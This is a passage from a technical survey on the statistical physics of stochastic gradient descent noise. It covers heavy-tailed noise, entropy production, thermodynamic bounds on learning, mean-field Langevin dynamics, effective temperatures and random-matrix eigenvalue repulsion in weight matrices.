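So far we have treated the noise as Gaussian because a batch gradient averages many examples. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) disputed this assumption in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*. It relies on the central limit theorem, which requires each term in the average to have finite variance. Without finite variance, sums converge to α-stable distributions, whose tails fall as a power law with tail index α below 2; α = 2 gives a Gaussian. They estimated α across several architectures, data sets and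 loss functions, and found highly non-Gaussian, heavy-tailed noise in every setting.

If gradient noise is heavy-tailed, the SGD equation needs Lévy noise, which makes sudden long jumps, and the Gibbs picture fails even when the noise is uniform. Under uniform Gaussian noise, the time needed to leave a minimum grows as exp(barrier/T), so raising the barrier from 10T to 20T makes the wait about 22,000 times as long. Under Lévy noise, a single jump can clear the barrier, so the wait depends mainly on the width of the basin. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) links the tail index to the speed at which SGD converges to a local minimum.

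Gradient noise cannot have infinite variance at fixed weights, because a finite data set has a largest per-example gradient. Whether the noise looks heavy-tailed at the batch sizes people use is still open. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) argues that estimating α assumes the noise is α-stable, so the estimate cannot test that assumption. In its experiments, all but a small part of the noise passed the Shapiro–Wilk test, which looks for any departure from a Gaussian, and the noise became Gaussian at large enough batch sizes. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the noise is Gaussian, since a small sample can miss rare events. The dependence on batch size is more informative, because a batch 100 times as large reduces Gaussian noise 10-fold but α-stable noise with α = 1.5 only 4.6-fold.

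Heavy tails can also arise in the weights when the noise at every fixed point is Gaussian. In the one-weight model from the section on heavy-tailed spectra, the curvature varies from batch to batch, so the noise grows with the distance w from the minimum. Its diffusion coefficient has the form D₀ + D₁w². Setting the current to zero gives

p ∝ (D₀ + D₁w²)^(−1 − h/(2D₁))

where h is now the average curvature. This is a power law, and |w| exceeds x with probability proportional to x^(−κ), where κ = 1 + h/D₁. For a Gaussian input of variance one, h is 1 and D₁ is η divided by the batch size.

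| Batch size | Learning rate | κ from the SGD equation | Exact κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 7 | 2 |

The equation explains where the tail comes from but badly underestimates it when the steps are large. With uniform noise, the equation would not produce the tail at all.

Huang and Deng cite this kind of multiplicative noise as a competing explanation to the Lévy account. They describe a theoretical result for squared error, where the noise shrinks along with the loss. In that result, escape depends on the logarithm of the loss barrier, so the escape rate is a power of the learning rate, not an exponential function of it.

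Researchers trace heavy-tailed gradients in language models to the uneven frequency of words. A token that occurs once in every ten million appears in about one in ten batches of a million tokens. It usually contributes nothing to the gradient and occasionally contributes a lot, so the gradient noise in its weights is far from Gaussian even at that batch size, although the noise has finite variance.

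## Entropy production and the irreversibility of training

In the two-weight example of the previous section, probability circulates round the minimum although the distribution of the weights stays constant. Entropy production measures how far such a process is from running equally well in both directions of time. It is the average of

ln [P(trajectory) / P(reversed trajectory)]

where the reversed trajectory visits the same points in the opposite order. At equilibrium the two probabilities are equal and the average is zero. An entropy production of 5 means that a typical trajectory is about 150 times likelier than its reversal.

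### The two-weight example

During a short time dt the weights move by Δ, which consists of the drift −Hθ dt and Gaussian noise with covariance 2D dt. Dividing the probability of this step by the probability of the step back leaves a logarithm of

−(H(θ + Δ/2))ᵀ D⁻¹ Δ

If the noise is uniform with temperature T, this is the drop in the loss divided by T, just as a body that releases heat raises the entropy of its surroundings by the heat divided by the temperature. To find the average, insert Δ. The drift contributes Tr(HD⁻¹HΣ) per unit time, where Σ is the stationary covariance, and the noise contributes −Tr H. In a steady state the starting distribution adds nothing, so

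entropy production rate = Tr(HD⁻¹HΣ) − Tr H

For H = diag(1, 3) and a noise matrix D with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, the entropy production rate is 13/3 − 4 = 1/3. One loop around the minimum takes 13.1 units of time and produces an entropy of 4.4, so a trajectory of that length is typically about 80 times more likely than its reversal. At a learning rate of 0.01 the loop takes about 1,300 steps, so the direction of time would be hard to see in a short run.

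The entropy production rate is zero in both examples without a current, where D equals the identity or H. Doubling D doubles Σ and halves D⁻¹, so the rate per unit time does not depend on the temperature. Scaling up the noise therefore does not make training more irreversible in this sense. The rate depends on the mismatch between the noise and the curvature, and some mismatch is normal. *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2018), which studies linear systems of this kind, notes that a generic one with several variables is irreversible.

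If the off-diagonal entry of D is c instead of 0.5, the rate is c²/(1 − c²). It rises to 4.3 at c = 0.9 and 49 at c = 0.99, and it diverges at c = 1, where the noise acts along only one direction.

### What a neuron must pay to learn

Stochastic thermodynamics, the field that assigns heat and entropy to individual noisy trajectories, came to learning through work on single neurons. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, studied a neuron that learns to attach one of two labels to each input. A spring-like force pulls each weight towards zero, a learning force pushes it according to the examples, and thermal noise shakes it. The entropy that a weight produces is the heat it releases plus the change in the entropy of its distribution. They proved that

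information learned ≤ entropy produced by the weights

The left side measures how much the neuron's prediction reduces the uncertainty about the true label. For one label it is at most ln 2, about 0.69.

Their simplest case has one weight and one example. If the learning force grows steadily to a strength ν over a time τ, the weight releases heat of

ν²(τ − 1 + e^(−τ))/τ²

With ν = 3, the neuron learns 0.44 of information and the entropy of the weight's distribution rises by 0.69. Switching the force on at once releases heat of 4.5, so the efficiency, which is the information learned divided by the entropy produced, is 8.5%. Switching the force on gradually over τ = 100 cuts the heat to 0.09 and raises the efficiency to 57%.

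A neuron that memorizes random labels cannot generalize. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) instead studies a neuron that learns a rule from a teacher neuron and is tested on new inputs. When the neuron has one weight or a very large number of weights, the information it learns about the label of a new input is at most the entropy that one weight produces. A neuron that mislabels 10% of new inputs has learned 0.37 nats, so each of its weights must have produced at least that much entropy.

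This bound soon becomes useless when there are many weights. Successive examples push each weight in conflicting directions, and the weights settle into a steady state that keeps releasing heat, as in the two-weight example. The entropy grows without limit while the information stays below 0.69. Goldt and Seifert obtained a sharper bound by excluding the heat that only maintains the steady state. Even by this measure, the three classic learning rules they examined reached an efficiency of only about 0.2.

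These bounds hold for any learning force of the kind considered, provided thermal noise acts on every weight. But in ordinary SGD the only noise comes from the choice of batch.

### Steps that have no reverse

Suppose a model has one weight w and two training examples, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)², and SGD uses one of them at each step with η = 0.1. From w = 0, the weight moves to 0.1 or −0.1. From 0.1 it can move only to 0.19 or −0.01, so it cannot return to 0 in one step. The reversed trajectory therefore has probability zero, and the entropy production is infinite. The same happens with almost any finite data set, because there are finitely many batches and SGD can reach only finitely many points in one step.

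Replacing the batches with Gaussian noise does not always help, because D may have no inverse. This happens in the two-weight example at c = 1 and in networks like those of Chaudhari and Soatto, whose batch noise has a very low rank.

Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, get round this by adding a little artificial Gaussian noise, with variance s², to every step. Let U be the gradient that the step uses, so that the weights move by −ηU. The forward step needs no help from the noise. The step back does, because the gradient still pushes the other way, and the noise has to supply a displacement of about 2ηU. For small steps the logarithm of the probability ratio is therefore about

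(2η|U|)²/(2s²) = 2η²|U|²/s²

This still diverges as s goes to zero, but multiplying by s² leaves a finite number, 2η²|U|². Ziyin and colleagues divide it by 8η to define a potential,

φ = (η/4)|U|²

The derivation gives the dependence on |U|². The factor 1/4 comes from the divisor, chosen so that φ matches a term already known from numerical analysis.

### The correction for finite steps

That known term answers the question of which smooth flow gradient descent actually follows. Gradient flow on the loss L for a time η moves the weights by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, while a gradient step moves them by −η∇L alone. Flow on the modified loss

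L + (η/4)|∇L|²

contributes an extra −½η²H∇L, which removes the difference up to terms of order η³. The quadratic loss ½λx² shows how well this works. A step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, which at ηλ = 0.2 is a factor of 0.8, or a decay rate of −ln 0.8 = 0.2231 per step.

| ηλ | True decay rate per step | Flow on the modified loss | Flow on the original loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0202 | 0.0202 | 0.02 |
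| 0.2 | 0.2231 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 1 | infinite (x reaches 0 in one step) | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.105, with x changing sign | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The correction removes most of the error at ηλ = 0.2 but fails near ηλ = 2, where the sharpest directions of real networks settle.

Ziyin and colleagues reach the same expression in two more ways. One compares a step with two steps of half the size, then with four steps of a quarter the size, and so on, and adds up the corrections to get (η/8 + η/16 + …)|U|² = (η/4)|U|². The other takes a step forwards and then a step with the sign of η reversed. On the quadratic at ηλ = 0.2, this ends at 0.96x instead of x. They compared all four measures on a quadratic loss and found that they agree at small learning rates. In the one-weight case at ηλ = 0.2, their methods give 94% of (η/4)|U|² for the discretization error, 81% for the entropy and 100% for the other two.

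φ measures the error of taking finite steps, but it does not detect a steady-state current. It is computed as if each batch's update were a deterministic step, so all batch noise counts as irreversible. For small η, the average of φ in the three two-weight systems is half the trace of D, which gives 1, 1 and 2. Their ordinary entropy production rates are 0, 1/3 and 0. The average of φ is therefore positive even in the first and third systems, which are in detailed balance.

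Itin avoids artificial noise by using the change in curvature between consecutive weight vectors. The mean and second moment of this change give a lower bound on how much the pairs of states differ from the same pairs in reverse order. This bound is easier to connect with data, but Itin does not equate it with the entropy production of the whole optimizer.

### Higher learning rates and smaller updates

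If finite steps add (η/4)|U|² to the loss, a higher learning rate η should push training more strongly towards weights where the updates are small. Ziyin and colleagues call this a principle of minimal dissipation. It contradicts the usual expectation that a larger learning rate makes the weights fluctuate more.

They tested it on a transformer with two layers and a width of 128, which learned to reverse sequences of 16 tokens. They replaced 5% of the target tokens at random so that the gradient noise could not vanish. After 1,000 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, they multiplied the rate by 5, left it unchanged or divided it by 5, and trained for another 1,000 steps. The squared update divided by the learning rate was lower at the higher learning rate. It was higher in linear regression, which has only one minimum, so training cannot move to another with less gradient noise.

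The result fits the theory, but it comes from only three random seeds per setting and has other explanations. A higher learning rate may have taken the transformer further through its training in the same number of steps. Adam also divides each gradient by a running average over roughly the last 1,000 steps, so a shrinking update shows that gradients have fallen relative to their recent past, not how noisy they are. The theory requires the update to be the gradient of some function, and Adam meets that condition only under further assumptions. Comparing plain SGD runs at equal loss, after the weights have settled, would be a stronger test.

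### Low fluctuation is not flatness

Averaging the modified loss over batches gives L plus η/4 times the mean squared batch gradient. Where many weight settings fit the data equally well, the average gradient is zero at each of them, and SGD drifts towards the one whose gradients vary least between batches. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) call the forces that cause this drift entropic forces and use them to explain why training sometimes finds flat regions of the loss and sometimes sharp ones.

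Many researchers expect SGD to find flat minima more often than sharp ones. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) concludes that it selects flat minima with exponentially higher probability. The low-fluctuation argument seems to support this, since gradient noise near a good fit can be proportional to the curvature.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, found a case that can be solved exactly in which the two part ways. Take a two-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs, each of which should copy its own input. The inputs are independent with variance one, and the labels contain noise with standard deviation 1 for one output and r for the other. The lower layer multiplies the two inputs by a₁ and a₂, and the upper layer by 1/a₁ and 1/a₂, so every choice of a₁ and a₂ fits equally well. The Hessian has the eigenvalues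 aₖ² + 1/aᵢ² for each pair of i and k, and the flattest choice is a₁ = a₂ = 1, with a sharpness of 2. The mean squared gradient, however, is

(1 + r²)(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(1/a₁² + r²/a₂²)

Both outputs have the same weight in the Hessian, but the output with noisier labels has more weight in the gradient noise. The minimum is at a₁² = √(2/(1 + r²)) and a₂² = r·a₁².

| Noise ratio r | Sharpness of the flattest solution | Sharpness of the solution with the least noise | Its mean squared gradient, relative to the flattest |
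|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 8.5 | 77% |
| 100 | 2 | 72 | 71% |

When the labels are equally noisy, SGD selects the flattest solution. When the noise is unequal, it selects a sharper solution with less noisy gradients, and the sharpness has no upper bound because r has none. Xu and colleagues proved this for linear networks of any depth, measuring sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. The sharpness of the selected solution doesn't depend on the initial weights, so the sharpness rises or falls to that value during training.

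They also trained fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers on regression and classification, and found that more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions. The sharpening stopped when they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training, which distinguishes this effect from the progressive sharpening described earlier, since that also occurs in full-batch training. They suggest that language models may sharpen for this reason, because some words are much easier to predict than others, but this remains a conjecture.

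The calculation assumes small learning rates and does not estimate how long the drift takes. It also leaves out the edge of stability. At r = 100 the preferred solution is stable only for η below 0.028, so a larger learning rate would keep SGD away from it. The counterexample concerns a connected set of equally good solutions, whereas the diffusion theory compares separate minima. The counterexample still shows that low fluctuation does not in general imply flatness.

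In any case, flatness would not determine how well a network generalizes. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex problems in which a flat minimum generalizes poorly, and shows that an algorithm designed to seek flat minima can end up at such a minimum.

### Limits on the speed of learning

Entropy production limits how efficiently the weights can move. Shifting a Gaussian cloud of weights by a distance d in time t, against uniform noise of strength D, produces an entropy of at least d²/(Dt), so halving the time doubles the minimum. Goldt and Seifert's formula for the heat reduces to this when τ is large. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) stresses that entropy production limits the path the weights take, not where they end up, and that too much of it should show up as instability or poor reproducibility rather than worse final performance.

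In September 2026 Kobayashi and Dechant (2026), in *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics*, bounded a different quantity, the rate at which the weights gain information about the process that generated the data. They use Fisher information. If the weights hold an amount F about some number α, an unbiased estimate of α from the weights has a standard error of at least 1/√F. The growth of F is at most the sum of two terms:

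- the drift budget, which is large when the average update depends strongly on α compared with the batch noise;
- the noise budget, which is large when the batch noise itself depends on α.

The first test is a one-weight regression, y = αx + noise, with α = 1, inputs of variance 1, label noise of 0.5, batches of 100 and η = 0.01. The gain peaks at 400 per step, which equals both the bound and the Fisher information in 100 fresh examples, so at the peak SGD extracts all the information in a batch. The peak comes after 404 steps, and the bound predicts 403. F then levels off at 80,000, or 200 batches' worth, because SGD at a fixed learning rate loses information from old batches as fast as it gains information from new ones.

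In a second test, the weights combined fixed bump-shaped functions to fit a sine wave. Information arrived sooner along directions with larger curvature, and the gain in each direction nearly reached its bound at the peak.

Both models are linear in their weights. The inequality also covers nonlinear networks, but both budgets contain D⁻¹, so it has the same problem as entropy production. If the average update has a nonzero component in a direction without batch noise, the drift budget is infinite and the bound does not limit the speed.

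### Entropy and electricity

The entropy production of SGD depends on the probabilities of paths through weight space, which are the same on an efficient chip and an inefficient one, so it does not measure the electricity a computer uses. Likewise, the heat in Goldt and Seifert's work flows into the thermal surroundings of a model neuron, not out of a processor.

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) calculates the resulting minimum for fitting a single slope by SGD, which comes mainly from erasing the data after each step. At the noise level of Kobayashi and Dechant's regression, each example holds about 52 bits in standard 32-bit numbers, so 400 steps with batches of 100 release at least 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Storing the numbers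 with 11 significant binary digits instead of 24 would halve this minimum and hardly change the path of the weight.

Huang and Deng draw an analogy in which the high entropy production early in training corresponds to erasing the random initial weights, and the steady production later corresponds to continually refreshing what the network has learned. They add that nobody has yet made the analogy quantitative for practical training.

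## Where the noise of SGD enters the wide-network limits

The models of SGD noise in the last three sections have one or two weights, and most wide-network limits leave the noise out. Three settings are simple enough to include both the noise and many weights: a two-layer mean-field network, the dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) of a large classifier, and the eigenvalues of a weight matrix.

### One batch moves every neuron

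Under the 1/N output scale, a step with learning rate εN changes the weights θᵢ of neuron i by

ε × (average of (y − f(x)) ∇ψ(x; θᵢ) over the batch)

where ψ is the neuron's contribution to the output. Let one unit of time stand for 1/ε steps. Batch noise then adds a variance of about εc/B to each weight per unit of time, where B is the batch size and c is the variance of one example's contribution. The width does not appear in this expression, so the noise vanishes in a wide network only if ε shrinks or B grows along with N. The limit of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos is the first case, with ε of about 1/N. With ε and B fixed, the noise survives at infinite width.

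It does not average out over the neurons either, because they all see the same batch. Suppose each neuron simply outputs its own weight wᵢ, so that f is the average weight, and let the labels have mean 1 and variance 1. With weight decay λ and one example per batch, a step gives

new wᵢ = wᵢ + ε(y − f − λwᵢ)

The random part εy is the same for every neuron. Differences between neurons therefore shrink by a factor 1 − ελ per step, and the output fluctuates like that of a single neuron. Its variance settles at

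ε / [(1 + λ)(2 − ε(1 + λ))]

which is 0.048 for ε = λ = 0.1, whatever the width.

The sequence of batches determines the path that the infinitely wide network follows. This fits Vyas and colleagues' observation that networks of different widths jump together when they see the same batches in the same order.

### Independent noise for each neuron

The limit changes if each neuron receives its own random kicks:

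dθᵢ = −∇[Ψ(θᵢ; ρ) + ½λ|θᵢ|²] dt + Gaussian noise with covariance 2T dt

Here Ψ is the potential from the noiseless mean-field equation, ρ is the distribution of the neurons' weights and T is a temperature that the experimenter chooses. This process is the mean-field Langevin dynamics. The kicks average out in the output as N grows, but they still spread the neurons, so the transport equation gains a diffusion term:

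∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇[Ψ + ½λ|θ|² + T ln ρ])

The term T ln ρ pushes neurons out of crowded regions. The whole bracket is the amount by which the free energy

F(ρ) = L(ρ) + ½λ ∫|θ|²ρ dθ + T ∫ρ ln ρ dθ

changes, up to a constant, when a little mass arrives at θ. F therefore falls at the rate ∫ρ|∇[…]|² until the bracket is constant, which means

ρ*(θ) ∝ exp(−[Ψ(θ; ρ*) + ½λ|θ|²]/T)

This Gibbs distribution solves a self-consistent equation, because Ψ depends on the output, which depends on ρ*. The solution is unique because L is convex in ρ and the entropy term is strictly convex. No probability current flows in the steady state, so it is a thermal equilibrium.

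In the example, Ψ = −(1 − f)w, so ρ* is a Gaussian with mean (1 − f)/λ and variance T/λ. The mean must equal f, so f = 1/(1 + λ), or 0.909 for λ = 0.1. The comparison below uses T = ε/2 = 0.05, the effective temperature of the batch noise under the usual formula.

| | Batch noise | Independent noise for each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output, N = 1 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Variance of the output, N = 100 | 0.048 | 0.00045 |
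| Variance of the output, N = 10,000 | 0.048 | 0.0000045 |
| Variance of the weights across a wide network | 0 | 0.5 |

With one neuron, batch noise and noise drawn independently for each neuron are nearly equivalent. In a wide network, batch noise makes the output fluctuate but leaves the neurons identical, while independent noise makes the neurons differ without making the output fluctuate.

### How fast the population reaches equilibrium

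*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) and *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) prove that the free energy converges exponentially. Let p be the Gibbs distribution that would result if Ψ stayed frozen at its current value. The proofs assume that p satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with a constant α, which means that for every distribution q

KL(q, p) ≤ (1/2α) ∫ q |∇ln(q/p)|² dθ

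where KL(q, p) is the relative entropy, the average of ln(q/p) under q. Written in terms of p, the free energy changes at the rate

dF/dt = −T² ∫ρ |∇ln(ρ/p)|² dθ ≤ −2αT² KL(ρ, p)

Because L is convex, the excess free energy F(ρ) − F(ρ*) is at most T·KL(ρ, p). Together, the two inequalities imply that the excess shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2αTt).

In the example, p is always Gaussian with α = λ/T, so the rate is 2λ at any temperature. For general networks, weight decay supplies the same Gaussian part. If |Ψ| never exceeds a bound M, the potential reduces α by at most a factor of exp(−4M/T), and the guaranteed rate is 2λ·exp(−4M/T). With M = 1, that is 0.037λ at T = 1 but 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸λ at T = 0.1, so the guarantee is useless at low temperatures, where the loss is lowest. Cooling gradually does not avoid the problem, because if T falls faster than 4M/ln t, the bound guarantees only a finite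 amount of total progress.

A network of N neurons also has an exact equilibrium, with density proportional to

exp(−(N/T)[L + (λ/2N) Σ|θᵢ|²])

With the entropy counted per neuron, the free energy at width N exceeds its infinite-width value F(ρ*) by at most v/(2N), where v is the variance of the output of a neuron drawn from ρ*, averaged over the data. For v = 1 and N = 10,000, the bound is 0.00005. It follows from comparing the true equilibrium with N neurons drawn independently from ρ*, whose expected loss exceeds L(ρ*) by v/(2N). The equilibrium minimizes the free energy over all joint distributions, so its free energy is no higher than theirs. Because L is convex, the free energy at width N also cannot fall below F(ρ*).

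*Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2024) shows that, for a convex loss, the log-Sobolev constant of the N-neuron equilibrium does not deteriorate as N grows, so finite networks approach equilibrium at a rate that does not depend on their width. The result covers some ReLU networks. These guarantees hold for all time, whereas the error bounds for noiseless training grow exponentially with time.

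These results apply to training with independent noise deliberately added to the updates, not to ordinary SGD. The batch noise in SGD is common to all neurons, acts along relatively few directions and disappears where the network fits every example, so the Gibbs state ρ* does not describe SGD's steady state.

### A temperature from correlations and responses

DMFT can include the real batch noise, and its correlation and response functions provide a temperature without assuming a Gibbs distribution. Take a single weight in a well of curvature h with uniform noise of temperature T. Its correlation with its own value a time t earlier is C(t) = (T/h)e^(−ht), and a small push changes it by R(t) = e^(−ht) a time t later. Hence

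R(t) = −(1/T) dC/dt

As Bordelon and Pehlevan show, the average response of a linear system is the average of e^(−ht) over its eigenvalues h, so with uniform noise the relation holds for any spectrum of curvatures. Integrating it gives

C(0) − C(t) = T × (response added up from time 0 to t)

In equilibrium, a plot of the accumulated response against the fall in correlation is a straight line with slope 1/T. For a system out of equilibrium, the slope of this plot defines an effective temperature, which may depend on t.

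Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, computed this plot for a single-layer classifier that separates two Gaussian clouds. The number of examples n and the input dimension d are both large, with n/d fixed, so the typical unit in this DMFT is one weight of a single neuron. At each step, each example is in the batch with probability b.

When the classifier cannot separate all the examples, SGD reaches a steady state, in which the plot was a straight line across all time lags. For n/d = 6, b = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the slope of this line gave an effective temperature of 0.015. The temperature rose with the learning rate and approached zero as the learning rate did.

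Mignacco and Urbani were surprised to find that, at a fixed learning rate, the temperature was highest at intermediate batch sizes. A likely reason is that their update sums the gradients in the batch instead of averaging them. If each example enters the batch with probability b, the variance of its inclusion is b(1 − b), which is 0.09 at b = 0.1, 0.25 at b = 0.5 and 0.01 at b = 0.99. Averaging divides this variance by b² and gives (1 − b)/b, or 9, 1 and 0.01, so the noise of ordinary SGD should fall steadily as the batch grows.

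They also studied persistent SGD, in which each example stays in or out of the batch for a while. The plot is curved at short lags, where the effective temperature starts at zero, and becomes straight at lags longer than the time over which batches stay correlated. The temperature starts at zero because the noise keeps pushing the weights in the same direction for a while, so they move smoothly, and at short lags the correlation falls as t² while the accumulated response grows as t. Longer persistence raised the effective temperature at long lags.

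By this measure, plain SGD does not depart from equilibrium in this problem, and persistent SGD departs from it only at short lags. However, the plot can detect unequal temperatures but not a current. The circulating two-weight example from the section on thermal equilibrium, averaged over its two weights, also gives a perfectly straight line with T = 1.

Even its test of unequal temperatures is weak here. If the noise were proportional to the curvature, the effective temperature for a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum of curvatures with q = 1/4 would fall fourfold as the fast directions decorrelate and the slow ones remain. But in the classifier with T = 0.015, strong weight decay keeps nearly all curvatures between 1 and 2.2. By a rough estimate, such noise would change the slope by only about 10% while most of the correlation decays.

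When the classifier can separate the examples, training stops at a solution and the effective temperature goes to zero. In this case, Mignacco and Urbani measured the noise by the final distance between two copies of the classifier that started from the same weights but drew different batches. For persistent SGD, this distance depended on batch size and persistence in the same way as the effective temperature did when the examples couldn't be separated. Noisier runs ended with fewer examples exactly on the margin, which indicates a wider part of the solution region.

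### Eigenvalues that repel each other

Random matrix theory describes how noise acts on the spectrum of a weight matrix. Let x₁, x₂, … be the eigenvalues of X = WᵀW. If a training step changes X by δX, second-order perturbation theory gives

new xᵢ = xᵢ + δXᵢᵢ + Σⱼ (δXᵢⱼ)²/(xᵢ − xⱼ)

with δX written in the basis of the eigenvectors. The squares are never negative, so random changes always push neighbouring eigenvalues apart. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, applied this to SGD. Suppose that in one unit of time (1/η steps) the noise in the off-diagonal entries of X has variance g², and that in the diagonal entries 2g². Then

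dxᵢ = −V′(xᵢ) dt + Σⱼ g²/(xᵢ − xⱼ) dt + Gaussian noise with variance 2g² dt

where V is a potential that represents the pull of the loss. The physicist Freeman Dyson introduced this process in 1962, and it is known as Dyson Brownian motion. The batch noise has variance η²/B per step, where η is the learning rate, so g² is η/B times a factor that depends on the loss.

To find the steady state, set the probability current for each eigenvalue to zero. Dividing by g² and the density P gives

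∂ ln P/∂xᵢ = −V′(xᵢ)/g² + Σⱼ 1/(xᵢ − xⱼ)

which integrates to

P ∝ Π |xᵢ − xⱼ| × exp(−Σ V(xᵢ)/g²)

with the product over all pairs. Physicists call this distribution a Coulomb gas, because the eigenvalues behave like charged particles that repel each other in a potential well. The noise strength g² plays the part of the temperature.

Two eigenvalues in a quadratic well V = ½κ(x − x₀)² show what this means. If s is their spacing, the two potentials add up to κs²/4 plus a term for their common centre. Hence

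P(s) ∝ s·exp(−κs²/(4g²))

This is Wigner's spacing formula with its scale set by g²/κ. The mean spacing is √(πg²/κ), and the mean squared spacing is 4g²/κ, twice what it would be without repulsion. For g²/κ = 0.01, the root-mean-square spacing is 0.2. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles g², which widens the spacing by a factor of √2, to 0.28.

Using a single noise strength g for every eigenvalue of WᵀW is only an approximation. A change δW alters the eigenvalue xᵢ by about 2√xᵢ times the component of δW along the corresponding singular vectors, so the noise grows with the eigenvalue. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) includes this dependence when the average gradient is negligible. Adding a linear restoring force gives a single eigenvalue a stationary gamma density. The paper presents this as support for heavy tails, but a gamma density falls exponentially at large x,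 so it is not a power law.

### Tests in Boltzmann machines and a small transformer

Aarts, Lucini and Park tested the theory on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a generative model whose weight matrix connects visible units, which represent the data, to hidden units. Their Gaussian version had ten units of each kind and learned a target spectrum with four pairs of equal eigenvalues. They trained 7,500 machines for each setting, with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 4 to 64.

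The learned eigenvalues never coincided exactly. The spacings followed Wigner's formula for all four pairs, and they fell on a single curve when each pair's spacings were divided by their mean. The mean spacing grew in proportion to √(η/B), as predicted. It was also proportional to √(9 − k), where k is the target eigenvalue, so the pair at k = 4.38 should be 1.8 times as far apart as the pair at k = 7.62. This is good evidence for the theory, in a model whose potential V is known.

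A second test used a 2 × 2 symmetric student matrix that learns to copy a teacher matrix. The batch noise vanishes as the student approaches the teacher, so Aarts and colleagues had to add artificial noise. The mean spacing was 1.87 times √(ηA/B), where A is the strength of the added noise. The predicted factor was √π = 1.77, but they note that the prediction ignores corrections for finite learning rates. The finite-step correction to the variance from the section on thermal equilibrium, 1/(1 − ηh/2), would account for the difference if ηh were about 0.2.

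Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, examined a transformer with about 210,000 weights and attention matrices of size 64 × 16. The spacings in one of these matrices agreed with Wigner's formula after 1,000 and 5,000 steps, but also before training, because the matrix started out random. The agreement is therefore not evidence that batch noise produces the repulsion. They trained the model with AdamW, whose steps adapt to the gradients, and did not test the dependence on η/B.

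Across the layers, the spectral density changed as 15% to 25% of the spectrum moved into a tail. In the first layer's key matrix, the share of the spectrum that fit the Marchenko–Pastur law fell from 99% to 80%, and the fitted variance rose from 0.34 to 0.76.

### Where the steady state fails

The Coulomb gas describes eigenvalues after they have settled, and in a wide network settling may take far more steps than any training run. Under µP, a single example would change each entry of a hidden matrix by about η/N, so batch noise adds a variance of about η²/(BN²) to each weight per step. If this noise were independent across weights, its accumulated variance would match the initial variance of 1/N after about NB/η² steps. Rearranging the eigenvalue spacings takes far less noise (see the section on heavy-tailed spectra), which accumulates in about B/η² steps. For η = 0.1, B = 100 and N = 10,000,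 the spacings settle in about 10,000 steps and the density in about 100 million, so the spacings can follow the Coulomb gas while the density is still far from its steady state.

Even in the small Boltzmann machine, the eigenvalues settle at very different speeds. The relaxation rate near a target k is proportional to (9 − k)/k², so the pair at 7.62 relaxes ten times more slowly than the pair at 4.38.

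*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) shows two other ways for the assumption to fail. The experiments trained the middle weight matrix of a tanh network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, to copy a teacher. Each run lasted 100,000 steps with batches of four. At small η/B and small initial weights, the eigenvalues settled near those of the teacher. With very large initial weights, the tanh neurons saturated, the gradients nearly vanished and the eigenvalues barely moved. When η/B exceeded about 1, the spacing between eigenvalues kept growing.

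The paper explains the growth with an equation for the average spacing s,

ds/dt = K + V̂·(η/B)/s

where K is the pull of the loss and V̂ measures the gradient noise. In a quadratic well K is −κs, so the two terms balance at some spacing for every noise level. In a tanh network the pull weakens as the weights grow, and strong noise can overcome it everywhere.

But the experiments varied the learning rate η and kept the batch size at four, so they cannot show that noise is the cause. At that batch size, a ratio of 1 means a learning rate of 4, and steps that large can overshoot even without noise. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) study a linear model trained with unlimited data and no batch noise, and they place the corresponding boundary at the step size where overshooting starts. Varying the batch size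 at a fixed learning rate would separate the two explanations.

Park and colleagues also derive a steady state for SGD near a minimum. Along a direction with curvature h, it gives the weights a variance of

(η/B)f / (2h + (η/B)h²)

where f is the mean squared gradient of one example. For small η/B this is the usual result. For large η/B it becomes f/h², which makes flat directions fluctuate so much that Park and colleagues suggest it as a possible origin of heavy-tailed spectra, although they call the argument schematic. But stable training requires ηh below 2 and a batch contains at least one example, so the second term in the denominator never exceeds the first. Stable training therefore never reaches the regime in which the variance is f/h².

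Aarts (2025), in *AI applications in QFT*, questions whether transformers have a final spectrum at all. The Coulomb gas needs a potential with a minimum for each eigenvalue, and nobody has identified such a potential for a language model.
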